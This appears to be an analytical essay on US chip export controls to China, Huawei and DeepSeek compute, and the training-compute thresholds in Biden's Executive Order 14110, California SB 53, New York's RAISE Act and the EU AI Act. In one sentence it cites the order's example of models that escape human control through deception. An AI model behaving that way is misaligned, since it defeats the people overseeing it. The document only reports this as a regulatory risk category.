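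Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is three times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute from all sources. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because the chips are far from China. This is a weak reason, since the chips in a training run mainly need to be close to one another. All these estimates predate the November 2026 BIS rule on large rentals.

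Individual data centres are easier to measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

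Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 123,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be only about 11 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

### How good its chips are

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips that year and Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

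The performance gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chips used to be small. TechInsights found that Huawei's original Ascend 910, announced in 2018, came within 20 percent of the peak performance of Nvidia's A100. TSMC made that chip, but US restrictions in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC. Nvidia's B300 now has nearly seven times the peak speed of Huawei's current Ascend 950 in 4-bit calculations.

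Huawei's chips have become less powerful when measured in H100 equivalents. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, equals about 0.76 of an H100, and the Ascend 950 equals about half of one. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors despite the controls. Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the 950, and it made the pieces of silicon about 40 percent smaller, probably because SMIC's process produces more defects and a large piece is more likely to contain one.

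SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to remain about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030. But SMIC's factories are not the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's most advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If those lines made only Huawei's Ascend processors, they could produce tens of millions a year.

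High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only about 240,000 contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of this foreign memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

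Chinese developers have made more progress in running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than in training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Baptista reported that when DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller model, V4-Flash. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

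In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, the version of the 950 with faster memory, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The chips are for inference, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them. The order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This is good evidence that Ascend chips work in a large commercial service, but a company can serve users on hardware that it would not choose for training.

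### How far behind its models are

Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how long Chinese models take to match the performance of American ones. In its data, which run at least to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November.

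Some comparisons make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That is consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in score can take months to close.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the argument that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but an independent index also ranked Kimi K3 third, behind those two models. Kimi K3 also drew the US government's attention to Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad, so it is doubtful evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware.

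The compute gap alone would suggest a longer lag. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach a given training-run size about 17 months later. Chinese developers can shorten the lag by concentrating their chips on a few models, using published research, and training on the outputs of American models (distillation). American companies have begun to crack down on distillation, which could lengthen the lag even if the supply of chips stays the same.

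### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Both performed close to leading American models. The reported cost of training V3 was so low that investors questioned how many chips AI companies would need, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The work took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

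2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have needed to average about 340 trillion FLOP/s, which an H800 can do.

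DeepSeek saved compute by activating only a small part of the model for each token and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. It also worked around the H800's slower links, partly by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, which can use more compute than the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. It assumes rented chips, so it doesn't show the cost of owning the cluster. At $30,000 per chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, not counting buildings or networking.

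DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, many with checkable answers, and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage cost $294,000, using 512 H800s. That figure excludes the cost of V3.

Opponents of the controls cite DeepSeek because it built a competitive model on chips that the US government had tried to make unsuitable for that purpose. Some add that a shortage of chips forced its engineers to find better methods. That is hard to establish, since any company wants cheaper training, and American developers also use mixtures of experts, as DeepSeek does.

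Supporters reply that the H800, which had all of an H100's processing power, was a loophole that BIS closed in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, so V3 required less than 2 percent of those that reached China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The supporters have the stronger argument. V3 is strong evidence that the October 2022 limits were badly drawn, but it can't show how well the stricter 2023 limits worked, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that those limits would have stopped. V4 is a more relevant test, and DeepSeek warned that it would have limited capacity to serve V4 until Huawei delivered more Ascend 950s. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek also expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, already about an eighth of OpenAI's, once those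 chips arrived.

### What would have happened without the controls?

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China could have bought every chip it wanted after 2022. Epoch AI's data on how far Chinese models lag begins in 2023, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls. Even if the lag has been stable, the controls could have had a large effect, because Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up.

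China's chip industry was also growing long before the October 2022 rule. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that China's effort to make its own chips began years before the current AI boom. The state had subsidised chipmakers since at least 2014, and Huawei was already selling the Ascend 910. Some of the growth in Chinese chips since 2022 would therefore have happened without the rule.

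Earlier decisions also complicate the comparison. The American move to cut Huawei off from TSMC and the Dutch block on extreme ultraviolet machines probably explain more of the gap in chip quality than the 2022 BIS controls do.

Stockpiles delayed the effect of each new restriction. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s before October 2023, lithography machines before the Dutch rules took effect, and foreign memory before December 2024. If Epoch AI is right that the stockpiled memory will run out this year, the effect on chip production may not be clear until 2027. Policy changes on the H20 and H200 make it even harder to tell which rule had which effect, especially since Beijing also limited purchases of both chips.

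Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, but they could not have matched American spending.

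### The strongest readings on each side

The best argument for the controls is how much compute China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would also have more raw speed than all the chips in ChinaTalk's count combined, including smuggled and rented ones. Huawei has too few chips even for its home market. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put its overseas sales on hold.

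Chinese companies' shortage of compute doesn't by itself prove that the controls are working, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to ration their services. But American companies are short of compute despite buying most of the world's best chips, whereas Chinese companies are using chips that are slower or years older.

The strongest evidence against the controls is that Chinese developers still got so much compute and their models stayed so close to American ones. Rented chips were the largest category in ChinaTalk's count, and renting them was generally legal until November 2026. Critics can also argue that the United States has given up a long-term advantage for a lead of a few months. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), published on a Chinese city government's website, describes V4 as a break with developers' near-total reliance on Nvidia's software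 and says the controls accelerated China's effort to replace that software. The city government has reason to celebrate that change, but Epoch AI also thinks that pushing developers onto Ascend chips could help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

The evidence that the controls reduced China's compute is much stronger than the evidence that they made its models worse. A lag of about seven months also delays a dangerous capability in Chinese models rather than preventing it.

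### Was Flynn right about import substitution?

Flynn predicted in 2020 that a chip ban would send Chinese buyers to Chinese chipmakers, which would use the money and imported equipment to build better factories until their chips replaced the foreign ones.

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and is expected to make 1.5 million in 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, it has already supplied chips with the combined computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, more than all the AI chips China has legally imported since 2020. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases explain part of this growth.

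However, Huawei's chips have not replaced foreign ones. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. This fits Flynn's claim that equipment controls would stop the process at the factory stage, but it does not test the claim cleanly, because the United States restricted chips and equipment almost together and its allies took most of a year to follow. SMIC expanded its advanced production using older lithography machines, so Chinese chipmakers got only some of the benefit Flynn feared.

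Flynn and Khan focused on lithography, but memory became the more immediate limit on chip production, and that limit may ease sooner. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output this year, and enough to make the loss of foreign chips much less damaging.

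Huawei also plans to stack layers of processing silicon, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without extreme ultraviolet lithography. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030. US controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, and Chinese buyers appear to be stocking up on them. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. In March 2026, the Chinese equipment maker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine.

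## How did a training-compute threshold enter US law, disappear and return through the states?

While BIS was restricting China's access to chips, it also began collecting information about the largest US training runs. None of the early proposals had included a legal duty to report such runs. President Biden created one on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, and President Trump abolished it on 20 January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the federal government now judges models by what they can do.

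### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that automatically find and exploit software flaws, escape human control through deception, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

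A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the order therefore required reports on:

- models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations
- computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and an internal network faster than 100 gigabits per second

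The number that two states later wrote into law thus began as a stopgap.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, sits almost exactly at the third threshold. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 / (4 × 10^19) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A developer with 20,000 H100s would need about five months to do the same work, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. The order also did not specify a bit length for the cluster threshold. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them would have met the threshold if it counted 8-bit operations.

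The biological threshold was far lower. A thousand H100s could pass it in three days. Even so, AlphaFold 2 used less.

Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, state who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected the runs and the weights from attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to cover any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. These provisions did not let the government stop a training run or delay a release.

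Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The act lets a president demand reports from companies and inspect their records. BIS argued that military suppliers would soon build these models into weapons and intelligence equipment, so the government needed to know who made them and how reliable they were. This reasoning fits a model the Pentagon might buy better than a chatbot that might help an amateur make a pathogen. Using the act spared Biden from asking Congress for a new law, but it also meant that the next president could end the duty without Congress.

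### Two rules that BIS never finished

BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new large cluster, that it planned within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Once a company had stopped these activities, it would still have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

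The proposal revised some of the order's definitions. It raised the network speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. It counted operations the same way as BIS's limits on chips. It also treated fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, as training. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the proposal didn't specify whether a developer should add successive runs together.

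BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed that number, came out a month after Trump revoked the order. Officials may still have learned about Grok-3 or its competitors beforehand, because companies had to report planned training runs, but BIS treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders can't judge how useful they were.

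The second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024), called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the companies would also have to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. In 2021, Khan had suggested similar checks on large cloud purchases.

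For these reports, Biden's order provisionally covered only models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented 20,000 H100s for five months could have exceeded the first threshold while staying below the second.

BIS finalised neither rule. The quarterly reports depended on Biden's order and lost their purpose when Trump revoked it within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the cloud rule also implemented an order on malicious hacking that Trump himself had signed on the last full day of his first term. BIS could therefore have continued with the identity checks. In March 2025 the AI law tracker AGORA still listed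 the rule as only proposed, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When BIS acted on remote access in November 2026, it regulated sales of chips to data centres abroad instead.

### California's two attempts

While Biden's order was still in force, California's legislature considered Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which combined the order's compute threshold with a minimum training cost. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, one version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold, but the minimum cost would have remained.

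At first, the cost test would have made little difference. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, running 100,000 H100s for 29 days costs about $139 million. But if rental prices fell by 30 percent, the same training run would no longer meet the test. The cost test would have gradually exempted models from the law as they became cheaper to train, whether or not they had become any safer.

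SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill with the same compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less of developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the bill doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill partly because it used size as a test of danger, which SB 53 still does.

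SB 53 settles the question about fine-tuning that BIS had left open by requiring developers to count the compute for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model appears to be exempt, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

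Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines that risk as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally. The summaries could matter a great deal if a company does not release its most capable models.

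Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold for a large developer.

Changing the threshold will take another law. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, according to a later California Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

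### New York copies the definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill originally had a cost test like SB 1047's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's.

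The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is still stricter than California's in several ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its major owners and people the state can contact. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The filing requirement comes close to creating a register of frontier developers, though it doesn't cover their chips or training runs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also write further rules.

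| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later fine-tuning | Creates a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year, for most duties | More than $500 million a year, for most duties |
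| Main duties | Prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut down, hire outside auditors | Publish a risk framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a risk framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first harmful violation, 30 percent for later ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
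| Start date | None (vetoed) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws also require a developer to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York can't enforce its law until January. California's has been in force for nearly a year, but the state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. It's too early to say whether officials learn much from the reports that they wouldn't have learned from the companies' voluntary publications. Legislators in both states acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but wanted to make the practice compulsory and more consistent.

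### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, but it has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order on 11 December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding.

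The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by algorithms, so the case doesn't directly test a compute threshold. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would have created federal rules and temporarily overridden some state laws. Congress had not enacted any such override by early December.

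California and New York both let a developer meet the duty to report incidents by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves it. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. But the federal government abolished its own reporting system and has not created a new one that the states could easily accept as equivalent.

### A classified test instead of a compute threshold

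In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix their systems first. The announcement prompted the administration to reconsider its hands-off policy.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final determination. Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also help the government choose those partners. The order describes the arrangement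 as voluntary and not intended to create a licensing requirement.

A capability test measures danger more directly than compute does, and can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But officials can only test a model that already exists, whereas Biden's order required companies to report large training runs while still planning them. The June order also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Biden's order would have covered that model at 10^23 operations if developers had trained it mainly on biological sequences. Developers can also calculate their own training compute, but they have to ask the government whether a model meets a secret standard.

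Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those working for American companies. Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day. On 26 June, the company said the government had allowed it to give Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was available worldwide by 1 July.

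The department imposed the ban in a private letter, as it had with some earlier chip restrictions. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist interviewed by ChinaTalk, explains that US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". An export rule could therefore affect a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the only export-control category designed for model weights belonged to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. It also considers the president's sanctions powers and concludes that "no single regime squarely supports the directive". The government had dropped a published control with a threshold of 10^26 operations, then restricted two named models without publishing a threshold.

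OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and said the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites a report that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. In it, Adam Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

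The administration was already in a bitter legal dispute with Anthropic, so the June ban alone might have reflected that dispute rather than a policy. OpenAI's delay makes that explanation less convincing. There is no public evidence of what would happen to a company that refused, and "licensing" may be too strong a word for a request. But the government had much more influence over these two releases than Biden's reporting rules had given it, and Trump had revoked those rules as a burden on innovation.

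Chatham House criticises the new approach for acting only shortly before release, which does nothing to slow development. It also objects that restricting foreign access excludes allied governments' AI safety institutes, which could help study the risks.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly exempts open models once their developers have released them. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which gives Chinese developers little reason to take part. New York's law will formally apply to any frontier model operating in the state, wherever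 its developer is based, though the state might struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing.

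## How does the EU's 10^25 threshold work, and has it kept up?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard. That number hasn't changed since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. Most of the dispute about the threshold comes from using a fixed number to apply a rising standard.

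### From a FLOP count to legal duties

The duties fall on a model's "provider", normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

The notification period can start before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method behind it.

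A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. A company whose 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model scores far below the leaders has a reasonable case. Training a leading model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't give a company one, because the European Commission won't accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only when it tells the provider that it agrees.

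The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute. The European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

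Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of any size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
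- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Most providers will probably show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and lists specific measures for meeting the duties. Those that don't follow it have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions.

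The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block but not rewrite. Its guidelines say it is "empowered" to do this. The Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, uses stronger wording, stating that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art".

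### Where the number came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The compromise reached that December put light duties on all such models and heavier ones on the most advanced.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were making at the time. That aim is a reason to set the number near the 2023 frontier, but it doesn't connect 10^25 to any particular danger. Epoch AI judged in *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) that a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, had probably passed the threshold.

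Biden's 10^26 threshold, set about six weeks before the EU deal, targeted the next generation of models, whereas the EU's applied to some that people were already using.

A run of 10^25 FLOP is also no longer very expensive. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, it takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, settle several questions that the Act left open. They don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

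The first of these questions is which models count as "general-purpose." The European Commission's indicator is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were research projects by academics and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover.

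The indicator depends on training compute rather than model size. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but meets it, because training on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls short, because training on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rules don't cover a model with only a narrow use, however much compute its training took. The Commission's examples include systems that transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. The rules presumably don't cover a model trained only on DNA sequences either, although Biden's order set a lower threshold for such models.

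For the 10^25 threshold, a provider has to add up nearly everything that made the model more capable:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
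| Training any existing weights merged into the model | Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation |

The EU threshold counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, unlike BIS's chip limits. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3's training, may finish sooner and pay less, but its FLOP total stays the same.

The treatment of distillation leaves a large gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and has Llama 3.1 405B write 2 trillion of them:

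Training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Writing the data: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The new model's total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama doesn't count, even though the new model learned from Llama.

The Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25. It also treats everything a provider builds on one main training run as the same model. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning months later, the model passes the threshold after its release.

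A company might also use a powerful model only internally. The Commission still considers the model to be on the market if the company uses it for work essential to a product or service it sells, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that the company uses only for its own research appears to be exempt, although companies may use some of the most capable models this way.

### Modifying someone else's model

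Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have trained, and treating each company as a provider would be unworkable. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of whichever threshold applies (10^25 or 10^23 FLOP).

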